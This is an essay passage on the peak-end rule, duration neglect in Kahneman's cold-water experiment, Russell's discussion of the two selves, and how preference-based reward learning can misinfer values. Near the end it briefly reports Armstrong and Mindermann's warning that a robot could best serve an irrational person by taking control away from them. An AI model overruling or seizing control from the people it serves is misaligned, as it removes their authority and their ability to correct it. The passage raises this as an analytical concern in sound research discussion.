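Of the 32 volunteers, 22 chose the long trial. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Neither the order of the trials nor the hand used affected the choice. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 new volunteers chose the long trial, so constant attention to the discomfort had not produced the result. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 volunteers, or two thirds, chose the long trial.

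The dial readings allow a closer test of the peak-end rule. For 21 of the 32 participants, discomfort fell by at least two points during the last 30 seconds, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so their two trials had about the same peak and end. The rule predicts no clear preference in that case, and five chose the long trial and six the short. Eleven people is a small sample, but the rule accounts for their choices as well as the majority's.

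### The arithmetic

The 21 volunteers whose pain fell had an average reading of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. To compare the two verdicts, suppose that their pain was constant at 8.5 for the first 60 seconds of either trial and then fell steadily to 4.4. (The real curves rose at the start, but they did so in both trials.) Summed pain, in points multiplied by seconds, is then

- short trial: 60 × 8.5 = 510
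- long trial: 510 + 30 × (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 510 + 193.5 = 703.5

and the peak-end average is

- short trial: (8.5 + 8.5)/2 = 8.5
- long trial: (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45

The long trial contains 38 per cent more total pain than the short one, but its peak-end average is 24 per cent lower, so the two measures rank the trials in opposite order.

The length of the warming period does not affect the second pair of figures. If the water had taken ten minutes to warm, and pain had fallen just as steadily from 8.5 to 4.4, the peak-end average would still be 6.45, while the sum would reach 4,380. The rule should not be trusted that far, because Kahneman and colleagues expect length to affect the judgement when an episode lasts much longer or shorter than people anticipated.

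### More than a dispute about adding

The volunteers' preference for the long trial violates temporal monotonicity, which is a much weaker requirement than summation and harder to give up. The two trials are related as episodes A and B were. The readings at 60 seconds were almost identical, at 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long, and the only other difference was the long trial's 30 extra seconds of pain, so no trade between intensity and length can justify the choice.

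The evidence suggests that the last 30 seconds were unpleasant and that the volunteers got nothing in return for them. Discomfort readings were still well above zero at the end, and no volunteer described the warming period as pleasurable. Interviews gave no sign that anyone wanted to prove he could endure more. Relief at taking the hand out was more intense after the short trial, which is a reason to choose that one.

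The volunteers might also have accepted extra pain to gain a less unpleasant memory, which would be a reason of sorts. Kahneman and colleagues disagree and call the choice a mistake. They think the volunteers chose the trial whose memory they disliked less, and trusted that memory as a guide to the experience. Their evidence is mostly that nobody mentioned any advantage of the long trial. This is suggestive, but the volunteers could still have had a motive they did not put into words.

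The volunteers' other answers support the simpler explanation. After choosing, they compared the trials on several scales, and on average they rated the long one as causing less discomfort overall and being easier to cope with. The first judgement is wrong however the discomfort is added up. It correlated 0.80 with their choice, while their judgement of which trial had lasted longer correlated only 0.16. One volunteer was overheard muttering that the choice they had made didn't seem to make much sense.

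Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the volunteers knew how long the trials lasted but did not use that knowledge. This may not be true of all of them, since only 17 of the 32 correctly identified the longer trial. Six thought it was the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. The low correlation between the volunteers' choices and their judgments of duration is better evidence that forgetting the length was not the main cause of those choices.

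### Seeing both trials at once

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues describe unpublished experiments in which people saw hypothetical profiles of a long trial and a short one together and almost always chose the short one. When people judge such profiles one at a time, most follow the peak-end rule, and their ratings favour the long trial.

So the preference for the long trial probably doesn't reflect a considered view that a good ending is worth 30 more seconds of pain. People who held that view would still prefer the long trial when shown both profiles. In the cold-water experiment, nothing prompted the volunteers to compare the trials second by second and notice that the long one contained the short one. They compared overall impressions that didn't include duration. However, the people in the side-by-side experiments had not felt the water, and one could argue that the volunteers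 knew something they didn't.

Kahneman and colleagues describe how this could create a dilemma for a doctor who wants to add a milder period to the end of a painful procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree if the doctor explained the plan in advance. But most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again, including some who might have refused it beforehand. We usually consider first-hand experience a better basis for consent than a description.

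More experience does not seem to remove the effect. Schreiber and Kahneman played people pairs of unpleasant sounds and asked which they would rather hear again. In one pair, one sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the other was the same but with four more seconds at 66 decibels. People tended to choose the longer sound in pairs like this, and they were no less likely to do so towards the end of a series of ten choices. Fading memory is an unlikely explanation, since one sound immediately followed the other.

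### How well the rule holds

The early experiments used short episodes in which people sat still and had one kind of feeling throughout, but researchers have since tested the peak-end rule on many other kinds of experience. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found an average correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgements, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66. The measure therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in those judgements. The first moment, the least intense moment and the overall trend all had weaker effects, and length had essentially none.

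The same meta-analysis found that the plain average of all moments had an effect comparable to that of the peak-end measure. This fits poorly with the idea that people remember little besides the peak and the end. The colonoscopy trial provides similar evidence. Average pain correlated 0.56 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the pain of the last three minutes, though the latter two combined might have done better.

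The choice between the two formulas hardly matters in the cold-water case, because an average also ignores length and also improves when a mild final period is added. Under the same assumptions as before, average pain is 8.5 in the short trial and 703.5/90, or about 7.8, in the long one, so the long trial still scores better. Total utility and remembered utility would therefore conflict even if endings had no special weight.

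Later experiments reproduced the usual peak-end pattern but suggested that a moment does not count for more simply because it comes last. What an ending means to people may matter more than its position. In a study by Fredrickson, students who had just met talked for three half-hour sessions. Those who believed the acquaintance was over judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session. Those who expected to meet again did not, although they had just finished the same session.

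The formula also leaves out the direction and speed of change. It gives the same score to an episode that stays at 4 throughout and one that falls steadily from 6 to 2, but Hsee and Abelson found that people's evaluations also depend on how fast things are improving or getting worse. The rule may not apply to small, simple positive experiences, since Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little evidence for it when children or adults judged them.

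Days, weeks and holidays are harder to study, because good periods tend to have good peaks and good endings, so a correlation between the remembered rating and the peak may only reflect how good the period was overall. In earlier work on everyday life, some studies found an effect of the peak, the end or both, and others found neither once they accounted for the average. Most of these studies had fewer than 80 participants. A study of holidays by Geng and colleagues reported strong effects but did not control for the average, so it cannot show that people gave the best and last days too much weight.

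Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) used much larger samples in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*. Several times a day for four weeks, 1,889 participants in Germany and Poland reported how happy they felt, giving 131,575 reports. They then judged their happiness in retrospect. The researchers tested whether a person's happiest and last moments helped predict that judgement once the average of all their reports was taken into account.

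The effects of the peak and the end depended on the question. When people rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", both had small effects, with standardised weights of 0.13 and 0.14, against 0.52 for the average. When the statement was about the past four weeks, only the end had a reliable effect, at 0.10. When people estimated their own average response, neither the best moment nor the last one mattered, although the best day and the best week had some influence. The clearest effects came from the one question that did not ask about the four weeks, so they are weaker evidence about how people judge an episode. The study also cannot test duration neglect, because everyone looked back on roughly the same length of time.

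In everyday life, remembered happiness seems to follow the average of people's momentary reports fairly closely, with a modest extra influence from peaks and endings. Participants also remembered being happier, more anxious and more stressed than they had reported at the time.

The effect of wording fits the idea that people judge an experience by what they can easily recall. In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences* (2015), the experimenters changed how memorable the negative items in a sequence were, and people's overall evaluations changed as predicted. A very intense moment stands out and the last one is fresh, so both are likely to come to mind when someone asks how the experience was. Duration rarely does unless the question mentions it. Kahneman and colleagues report that people universally agree that duration is relevant once someone draws their attention to it. A volunteer's verdict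 on the cold water may therefore depend on whether the experimenter simply asks which trial he would rather repeat or first points out that one trial was the other plus 30 seconds.

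## Kahneman's and Russell's conclusions about the two selves

In both 1993 and 2011, Kahneman called the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. But over those years he changed his mind about how much people's feelings at each moment matter compared with how they look back on their lives. Russell drew on the 2011 book, which Kahneman wrote while his view was still shifting. He found in it both a challenge to preference-based AI and some help in answering that challenge.

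### From pleasant moments to satisfying lives

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) sided with the experiencing self, proposing to assess a person's happiness from a dense record of instant utility. In his proposal, the value of an episode is the integral of that record over time, and a person's objective happiness during a period is the record's average. The integral and the average rank periods of equal length the same way, but they can rank episodes of different lengths differently, as they do for the cold-water trials.

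In Kahneman's account, the brain continuously evaluates the current state as good or bad. He thought a purely hedonic idea of instant utility was too narrow, so his record of experience covered more than bodily pleasure and pain. But he gave little weight to people's later judgements of an experience, which ignore duration and "can yield absurd preferences". He also warned that inferring how people feel from what they prefer is risky.

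In *Living, and Thinking About It*, Kahneman and Riis (2005) described the same gap in ordinary life. In a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, the women's overall judgements of their lives correlated only 0.38 with how they had felt during a particular day. Income correlated 0.20 with life satisfaction but 0.05 with enjoyment of the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, yet reported slightly better moods.

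Kahneman and Riis asked readers to imagine two countries. In one, people are dissatisfied with their lives but consistently cheerful, and in the other they are satisfied but usually sad or angry. Kahneman and Riis expected most people to think the cheerful country is better off. However, they thought dissatisfaction could matter more than mood within a single country, because social movements arise when dissatisfied people agree on what to blame. They urged researchers to give the experiencing self proper attention, but did not give a general account of what well-being is when mood and life satisfaction diverge.

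By *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman had moved to what he called a hybrid view, in which both selves count. People identify with their remembering self and care about the story of their lives, so he thought a theory of well-being could not ignore what they want. He also thought it could not consider only what people think about their lives and ignore what happens in them. He did not say how to weigh the two selves against each other, and admitted that the problem was harder than he had first thought.

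Kahneman still considered the cold-water choice a "manifestly absurd" mistake. He wrote that anybody choosing for a volunteer would undoubtedly pick the short trial. He traced the error to System 1, his name for fast, automatic thinking. When people think deliberately, which he calls System 2, they believe that duration matters, but their memories omit it. The volunteers therefore fell short of a standard they probably held themselves. Kahneman thought the same bias could cause a far more serious loss than 30 seconds of comfort, by leading people to give up a long happy period because it was likely to end badly.

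Kahneman went further in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler). Cowen asked why people do not spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman replied that people do not try to maximise happiness in that sense. He said they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads in completely different directions, and that this was one reason he had left happiness research. He added that happiness feels good in the moment, but the moment passes instantly and people keep only their memories.

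Kahneman had said much the same a month earlier to Amir Mandel of the newspaper Haaretz. The blog Conversable Economist (2019) quotes that interview alongside examples from the researcher Cassie Mogilner Holmes. A weekend in front of the television is pleasant, but people soon forget it and may feel guilty about it. A day at the zoo with young children may be frustrating for hours and still become a happy memory because of one delightful moment.

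Mitrouchev goes too far in reading the Haaretz interview as a declaration that Kahneman no longer believed in his research programme. In the passage Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman says that he still thinks happiness in the moment is important, although most people are not interested in it. He had changed his mind about what people want, and it is a further step to conclude that what they want is what is good for them. A preferentist takes that step by definition, but Kahneman had reasons to hesitate. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* (2018), he argued that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons. In 1999 he had also pointed out that people may change their standards for calling themselves satisfied, so their satisfaction can change when their experience has not.

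Kahneman's later view does not make the longer trial a better choice. "Remembering self" can mean either a person's estimate of how bad an episode was or their wish for a life they can look back on with satisfaction. The estimate can be wrong, but a record of moments cannot show that the wish is false. Because 30 seconds in cold water does not affect anyone's life story, the volunteers' choice is evidence of how they estimated the trials and reveals almost nothing about that wish.

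### Russell's reading of Kahneman

Russell discusses the two selves in a short passage of *Human Compatible* headed "Experience and memory". He presents Kahneman as the most prominent of several psychologists who doubt that each person has a single self whose preferences are sovereign, as Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy seems to require. Edgeworth's imaginary instrument would measure the experiencing self. The remembering self is "in charge" when someone makes a decision. Russell then describes the cold-water experiment, but he overstates its result by reporting that the great majority of people chose the longer trial, when two thirds did.

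Russell also raises the problem in the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), which list ways in which real people are difficult for a machine to learn from. The list includes limited reasoning, emotion and nastiness, as well as "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences", for which the example is Kahneman's two selves.

In the book, Russell finds Kahneman ambivalent. Kahneman writes that the remembering self simply made a mistake about the cold water, but also that "a theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained". These statements are easier to reconcile than Russell suggests, because the first is about one choice and the second is about well-being in general. A person can misjudge a painful trial and still be entitled to care about the story of their life. Russell also stops quoting just before Kahneman rejects theories that consider only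 what people think about their lives. Kahneman's full position therefore gives less support to building a machine whose sole objective is to satisfy preferences.

Russell gives several reasons why the experiencing self should not simply overrule the remembering self. They concern how to add up moments, how much authority settled tastes have, and how memories affect later life.

### One great pleasure or five small ones

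Russell writes that no law requires people to rank experiences by the sum of their moments. He imagines Harriet choosing between two sequences of hedonic values, [10, 10, 10, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 40, 0, 0]. The first has the higher sum, 50 against 40, but she may prefer the second, perhaps because she cares about the maximum. AI researchers usually model an agent as maximising a sum of rewards. Russell says they first did so for mathematical convenience and that the later justifications rest on technical assumptions that may not hold in reality.

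Russell is right that Harriet's preference is not an error, but it is compatible with more of Kahneman's theory than it seems. The first three axioms in *Back to Bentham?* allow an observer to convert each level of feeling into a value before adding, for example by squaring the level of each pleasure. The single moment at 40 is then worth 1,600, and the five moments at 10 are worth 500 in total. Harriet can add up her moments and still choose the second sequence, as long as she thinks one pleasure at 40 is worth more than five at 10. She has to reject adding only if the numbers already measure how much each moment is worth to her.

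The table extends Russell's example to the cold-water trials, which he does not do himself. It uses the same simplified dial readings, and squared pains count as negative in the second rule.

| Rule | Five moments at 10 | One moment at 40 | Cold-water trial favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50 | 40 | Short |
| Sum of squared levels | 500 | 1,600 | Short |
| Most intense moment | 10 | 40 | Neither |
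| Peak-end average | 10 | 20 | Long |

Three of the four rules support Harriet, but only the peak-end average also supports the volunteers. Someone who judges a painful episode by its most intense moment should be indifferent between the trials, because the worst moment is the same in both. Judging it by its mildest moment might favour the longer trial, but that would be a very strange way to judge pain. The defence of Harriet therefore does not extend to the volunteers. She accepts a smaller sum in return for an extraordinary moment, whereas they accepted more pain and got nothing comparable. Their choice violates temporal monotonicity, a principle one can keep even after rejecting summing.

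Someone could reject monotonicity too, if they valued improvement so highly that they would accept extra pain to have an episode that gets better. No mathematical law forbids that, but hardly anyone showed such a preference when comparing the profiles side by side. Russell is right about what logic permits, but a machine also needs evidence that a particular person has this unusual preference.

### Pepsi and pain

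Russell's example of a settled taste is Harriet, who has tried Pepsi and Coke and now strongly prefers Pepsi. He writes that it would be absurd to force her to drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure during each trial added up to a higher total for Coke.

The absurdity comes partly from the use of force. It would also be wrong to drag a volunteer's hand out of the water at 60 seconds when he had asked for 90. But a machine can inform people without compelling them, so it matters more whether the readings are relevant to what Harriet wants. They probably are not. She makes no claim about totals when she asks for a Pepsi. She may like its sweetness or associate it with childhood summers, and she could see the readings and keep drinking it without contradicting herself.

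Unlike Harriet, the volunteers made a claim. On average, they rated the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, and those ratings closely matched their choices. Russell's example would resemble theirs if Harriet preferred Pepsi because she believed it gave her fewer headaches, and a diary showed that she had more headaches on the days she drank it. Even then, nobody should force Coke on her. But the diary would matter because, like the volunteers' dial readings, it would correct a belief on which a choice depends.

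*Human Compatible* already allows for this kind of correction. In one example, Harriet avoids durian because she is convinced she will dislike it, then finds it sublime when someone slips some into her fruit salad. Russell concludes that people can be wrong about their own preferences and that a tactful machine could help by alerting them. He contrasts preferences well grounded in experience with those that come from prejudice, fear of the unknown or weak generalisation. The cold-water volunteers complicate that contrast, since they had experienced both options within the hour and still misjudged them.

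Some preferences are much harder to classify than those about the drinks or the water. A colostomy is an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Kahneman reports that researchers who sampled the experience of colostomy patients found no difference in happiness between them and healthy people. Yet the patients said they would accept a shorter life to live without the colostomy. People who had since had their colostomy reversed remembered the period as awful and would give up even more years to avoid going back.

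Kahneman explains this by a *focusing illusion*, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. A question about the colostomy makes patients think of it, although they spend most of their days thinking of other things. If they want to be rid of it because they believe it makes them miserable most of the time, the record of their moods shows they are mistaken, as the headache diary shows Harriet is. But they may want an intact body whatever their mood, and then the record is no more relevant than the hidden readings for Pepsi. The two groups of patients could have identical moods and make identical requests, so a machine could tell them apart only by finding out why they wanted what they asked for. If it guessed wrong, someone could lose years of life.

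### Ninety-four seconds of recall

Russell defends the remembering self by pointing out that memories are also experiences. He writes that the memory of a wedding day, the birth of a child, or an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam can carry someone through years of drudgery. He suggests that the remembering self may be judging how an experience will affect the rest of life through the memories it leaves. He adds that it is presumably better than the experiencing self at judging what a person will remember.

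Kahneman agrees that later memories count. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he adds the time people spend dwelling on a moment to the duration of that moment, so a brief, awful event that causes post-traumatic stress is weighted by all the misery that follows. Kahneman and Riis treat a college graduation the same way. People look forward to it for a long time and often think back to it. All those feelings count, but the moment of graduating has no special weight of its own.

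On this account, future memories are a reason to extend the record beyond the end of an episode, but an observer still adds up moments. Russell's argument can therefore show that the longer trial is better in total if the memories make enough difference, but it does not give the remembering self any separate authority.

Neither Russell nor Kahneman works out how much difference the memories of the cold water would have to make, but the simplified dial readings allow a rough estimate. The longer trial contains 193.5 more units of pain, measured in points multiplied by seconds. Its peak-end rating is 8.5 − 6.45 = 2.05 points lower. Suppose that recalling a trial hurts as much, second for second, as its remembered rating. After T seconds of recall, the total pain is

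- short trial: 510 + 8.5T
- long trial: 703.5 + 6.45T

The totals are equal when T = 193.5 / 2.05, or about 94 seconds. If a person spends more time than that recalling the trial, the longer trial causes less total pain.

The figure of a minute and a half is low because it rests on the extreme assumption that recall hurts as much as the rating indicates. Remembering cold water hurts much less than having a hand in it. If recall hurts a tenth as much as the rating indicates, the person has to spend nearly 16 minutes on it, and if it hurts a hundredth as much, more than two and a half hours. Hardly anybody would brood for that long over a harmless laboratory task. The volunteers also already remembered both trials when they chose, so a repeat would have changed their memories less than a first experience does. Kahneman accepts that choosing by the quality of the memory can be right when an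 experience might cause post-traumatic stress, but says the cold water was not such an experience.

Colonoscopy is a better candidate. In the randomised trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, the gentler ending added about a minute and lowered remembered discomfort by half a point. If one takes 1.7, the average for the last three minutes, as the pain of the added minute, the same calculation gives 1.7 / 0.5, or about three and a half minutes of recall at full strength. At a tenth of that strength, it gives about 34 minutes. A patient who dreads the next examination could easily spend that long thinking about the last one over several years. The calculation leaves out any medical benefit from returning.

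The argument is most convincing for Russell's own examples. A couple may talk about their wedding for decades and spend more hours enjoying the memory than the day itself lasted, so even a tense and exhausting wedding could be well worth having. But people differ in how much they revisit their memories. In Conversations with Tyler, Kahneman said that many people treat vacations as an investment in memories, whereas he almost never went back to photographs on purpose. A machine planning a holiday for him should have given more weight to the days themselves than one planning a holiday for somebody who loves photo albums.

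People may also be poor at predicting what they will remember. Kahneman writes that "I will always remember" is often a false promise or prediction, and he bets that many of the things people say it about will be long forgotten ten years later. Russell may be right that the remembering self predicts this better than the experiencing self, which predicts nothing. But someone who has just come home from a trip knows only how vivid the memory is that week. A record of which past trips they still talk about would probably be a better guide.

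### Two films of a future life

In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats a preference as ultimately a choice between two films of one's future life, experienced in compressed form. He accepts that nobody can make this choice in practice, though he thinks a clear preference would often emerge long before the films were complete. But he insists that the question has an answer, which depends on who the person is now, just as the question of whether they will like durian when they try it has an answer.

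This definition has the advantage of covering a whole life. A film would show every occasion on which the person later recalled a painful procedure, and any examination they avoided because of it. Read objected that a total for one episode always leaves out some of its effects on the rest of life. Because the films include those effects, the viewer does not have to estimate how many minutes of recall to add.

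But the viewer chooses after watching, and so judges from memory, as the volunteers did. If the films affect people as real experiences do, the best and worst scenes and the endings will probably influence the choice far more than the length of anything in between. Compression makes this worse, because ten years of mild contentment might take up a few minutes of film, and the viewer would never feel how long they lasted. In his passage on the two selves, Russell does not mention that his own definition leaves the choice to the remembering self.

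Psychologists have tested something close to the choice between films. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people in three studies to judge how desirable various lives were. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same kind of life with extra, mildly pleasant years. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for extra years that were only moderately bad. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

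As in the cold-water experiment, the sum and the judgement, represented here by the peak-end average, move in opposite directions. In an invented example, fifty years at a level of 8 have a sum of 400 and a peak-end average of 8. Five more years at 2 raise the sum to 410 but lower the peak-end average to 5. Fifty years at −8 have a sum of −400 and a peak-end average of −8. Five more years at −4 lower the sum to −420 but raise the peak-end average to −6.

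A simple average per year would also fall in the first case and rise in the second. But an average does not depend on when the extra years occur, and Diener and colleagues found weaker effects when they put moderately intense years in the middle of a life than when they added them at the end. The ending therefore seems to have an effect separate from the average.

These judgements might still express something people value, such as a wish for a life with a good shape. The value of being alive cannot explain them, because it would make the additional pleasant years an improvement too. But someone who cares about the story of their life could sincerely think that a brilliant life is better without many slightly dull years at the end. In 2011 Kahneman wrote that it makes no sense to evaluate an entire life by its last moments, or to give its length no weight. By 2018 he thought that people wanted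 a good story, which makes these judgements harder to dismiss.

If a user's verdict on the films followed the James Dean effect, a machine that treated it as final would have a reason to choose the user's early death over five more mildly pleasant years. Most people about to live those years would surely want to live them. The participants in the studies were rating lives on paper, and they might have chosen differently if the years had been their own. Even so, the studies are a reason not to assume that a judgement of a whole life gives proper weight to all its parts.

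### Watching the films side by side

A defender of Russell's definition can reply that it allows the viewer to play both films side by side, pausing and going back, instead of watching one after the other. For the cold water, the two films would be identical for 60 seconds. Then one would show the hand coming out of the water, while in the other it stayed in and continued to hurt. A viewer who saw this would probably choose the shorter trial, like the people who compared the profiles on paper. Someone watching the two wonderful lives would likewise see one stop while the other went on pleasantly.

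This is a good answer when one film is the other with something added, but few real choices have that form. In one of Russell's examples, a careers counsellor offers a school leaver a choice between becoming a librarian or a coal miner. Those films differ from the first day of work onward, so neither has an added piece for the viewer to notice. The viewer has to sum up forty years of each life and compare the results. Peaks and endings are likely to dominate if the viewer does this from memory, and keeping a running tally of how each moment felt means adding up moments again, which Russell says nobody is obliged to do.

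No one can feel two lives at once, either. Adjacent screens can show how long the pain lasts in each film and how high the dial goes, but the viewer has to go through the lives one at a time to know what each is like from the inside. Suppose a viewer does that with the two cold-water films and picks the longer trial, then switches to the shorter after seeing both recordings together. Harsanyi would presumably count the second choice, because the viewer now has the relevant facts. Russell's definition does not determine which choice is the preference. He is confident that the question has an answer based on who the person is now, but here the same person has made two different choices within minutes.

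## What a machine infers from human choices and ratings

AI researchers routinely show people two short recordings, for example of a simulated robot, and ask which is better. A machine uses many such answers to estimate a reward for each thing that can happen, then learns to act in ways that earn the most reward. If the answers are the volunteers' choices between cold-water trials, the usual method implies that the last 30 seconds of pain were worth having.

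### The comparison model

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each course of events a score R and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, and its size reflects how often people choose A. The model treats a disagreement between two people and one person's mistake as the same kind of noise.

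Researchers usually use an additive reward model, in which R is the sum of the rewards for each step. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe how the machine adjusts its estimated rewards until the courses that people preferred tend to have the higher sums. A learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that maximises the sum. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, also add up rewards across steps. They say that they do so for simplicity and mathematical convenience, and that it may seriously misrepresent how people judge.

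### Seventeen choices out of 21

Of the 21 volunteers whose discomfort clearly fell as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, or 81 per cent. To reproduce that share, the model needs

R_long − R_short = ln(17/4) ≈ 1.45.

Both trials begin with the same 60 seconds, so the rewards for those seconds cancel out and the whole difference belongs to the last 30. Spread evenly, it gives each of those painful seconds a reward of about +0.048. (With all 32 volunteers, of whom 22 chose the long trial, the figure is +0.026.)

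A machine maximising this reward would prolong the pain. If the warming period lasted 60 seconds instead of 30, the model would predict that 95 per cent of people would choose the long trial. Because the first minute is the same in both trials, the choices don't show whether it was good or bad. A machine that ties reward to water temperature could put the hand straight into the milder water and leave it there.

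More data could correct this mistake. If an experimenter offered people either 30 seconds in the milder water or nothing, the model predicts that 81 per cent would choose the water, but hardly anyone would. To fit that result, the model would need a negative reward for the milder water, and it would then fail to predict that people prefer the trial with more of it. An additive model can fit both choices only if the reward for a moment can depend on what came before.

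The even spread is also an assumption, since the choices determine only the total. A reward of −0.1 for each of the first 29 extra seconds and +4.35 for the last one would fit equally well. Verma and Metcalf note that many reward functions usually fit the same preferences, and that without enough data, the one a machine learns is arbitrary. They train a second network to predict what happens next, and give more credit to the moments it relies on most, because people may attend to the same moments. On simulated robot tasks, this method had success rates of at least 80 per cent with as little as half the usual feedback. But those tests used a hand-coded reward for each step as the target, so they cannot show whether people judge by adding up steps.

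### Three explanations of the same choices

A peak-end model fits the choices as well as the additive one. Let R be −k times the peak-end average, which was 2.05 points lower for the long trial under the simplified dial readings. With k = 0.71, the long trial again leads by 1.45. A machine maximising this score would add a milder ending to every painful episode, however long that ending was, because length does not enter the score.

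A third explanation is that the volunteers wanted as little total pain as possible but chose from inaccurate memories, which followed the peak-end average. The same k describes how strongly memory influences choice, and the predicted share is the same. But the machine should now choose the short trial, because it contains less pain.

| Explanation | What people value | How they choose | Predicted share for the long trial | What the machine would do |
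|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rewards | The sum of step rewards, including +0.048 for each extra second | By what they value | 81% | Prolong the ending |
| Peak-end values | A mild peak and a mild end | By what they value | 81% | Add a milder ending |
| Peak-end memory | As little total pain as possible | By a memory that leaves out length | 81% | Stop at 60 seconds |

The last two explanations make identical predictions for every choice people make from memory. A machine in an assistance game could assign a probability to each, but Bayes' rule changes their odds only when one predicts the behaviour better. After a thousand more choices from memory, the odds would still be the ones the designer set at the start.

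### Separating values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is a general problem. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which includes all their skill and biases and turns those wants into behaviour π. An observer sees only π, so any pair with p(R) = π is compatible with the evidence. The peak-end values explanation pairs a peak-end reward with a planner that makes no mistakes, while the peak-end memory explanation pairs a reward based on total pain with a planner that misremembers.

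Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the person for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

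The theorem applies even to the cold-water experiment, where behaviour might seem to distinguish peak-end memory from peak-end values. People who compare the two profiles side by side prefer the short one, which fits peak-end memory and seems to count against peak-end values. But a defender of peak-end values can reply that the mistake occurred in the side-by-side comparison instead, and no record of behaviour rules that out.

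When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and they find that three of the simplest pairs are absurd. In the first, the person wants nothing. In the second, the person always wants exactly what they do at that moment, so they never make a mistake. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do, so they always fail. These pairs are simple because each program needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines.

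A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it, and their result assumes a reasonable programming language. They also show that reversing both parts of a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length. An account in which a volunteer dislikes pain and is fairly good at avoiding it is therefore about as simple as one in which the volunteer loves pain and is bad at getting it.

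A machine that preferred the simpler of the two peak-end explanations would even choose the longer trial for the volunteer. Peak-end values need one rule for both what people want and how they choose, whereas peak-end memory needs two. The machine would give him more pain because the first explanation can be written as a shorter program, which has nothing to do with his interests.

The machine therefore needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot learn these from observation alone. Asking the volunteers whether they made a mistake would not avoid the problem, because people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known puzzle about risky choices, the participants disagreed about which answer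 was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Russell replied to this result on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He imagines that the chess champion Garry Kasparov secretly wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing excellent moves and looked delighted when he won. This is logically possible, but Russell thinks it makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone always takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be silly to say that they prefer the coal. He proposes assuming only *minimal rationality*, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. A machine can start with those cases and move on to harder ones. He thinks he and Armstrong differ mostly in emphasis.

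Russell is right that nobody needs to worry about the reversed Kasparov. The cold-water case is harder because both peak-end explanations are sensible. A volunteer who remembered the long trial as less unpleasant may have thought it the obvious choice, but someone looking at both profiles side by side would obviously choose the short one. Minimal rationality helps only after someone decides which situation shows people's preferences more clearly. The side-by-side comparison seems to, because it leaves nothing to remember or calculate, but that is a judgement about good reasoning that the machine would not find in the data.

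A machine that treats a person's choices as mistakes also has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot would best serve an irrational person's preferences by taking control away from that person.

### What momentary readings would add

Dial readings from the trials would give the machine evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea in a poker example. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that he has an even better hand. She calls in either case, but an observer who knew the algorithm she follows, and what its symbols stand for, could tell whether she considered the cards or Bob's manner.

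The readings would resolve part of the cold-water case. They show that the last 30 seconds hurt, which contradicts the additive explanation if its rewards are supposed to be feelings. They also show that the volunteers were wrong to believe the long trial caused less discomfort. If that belief led them to choose the long trial, it is the best evidence for peak-end memory.

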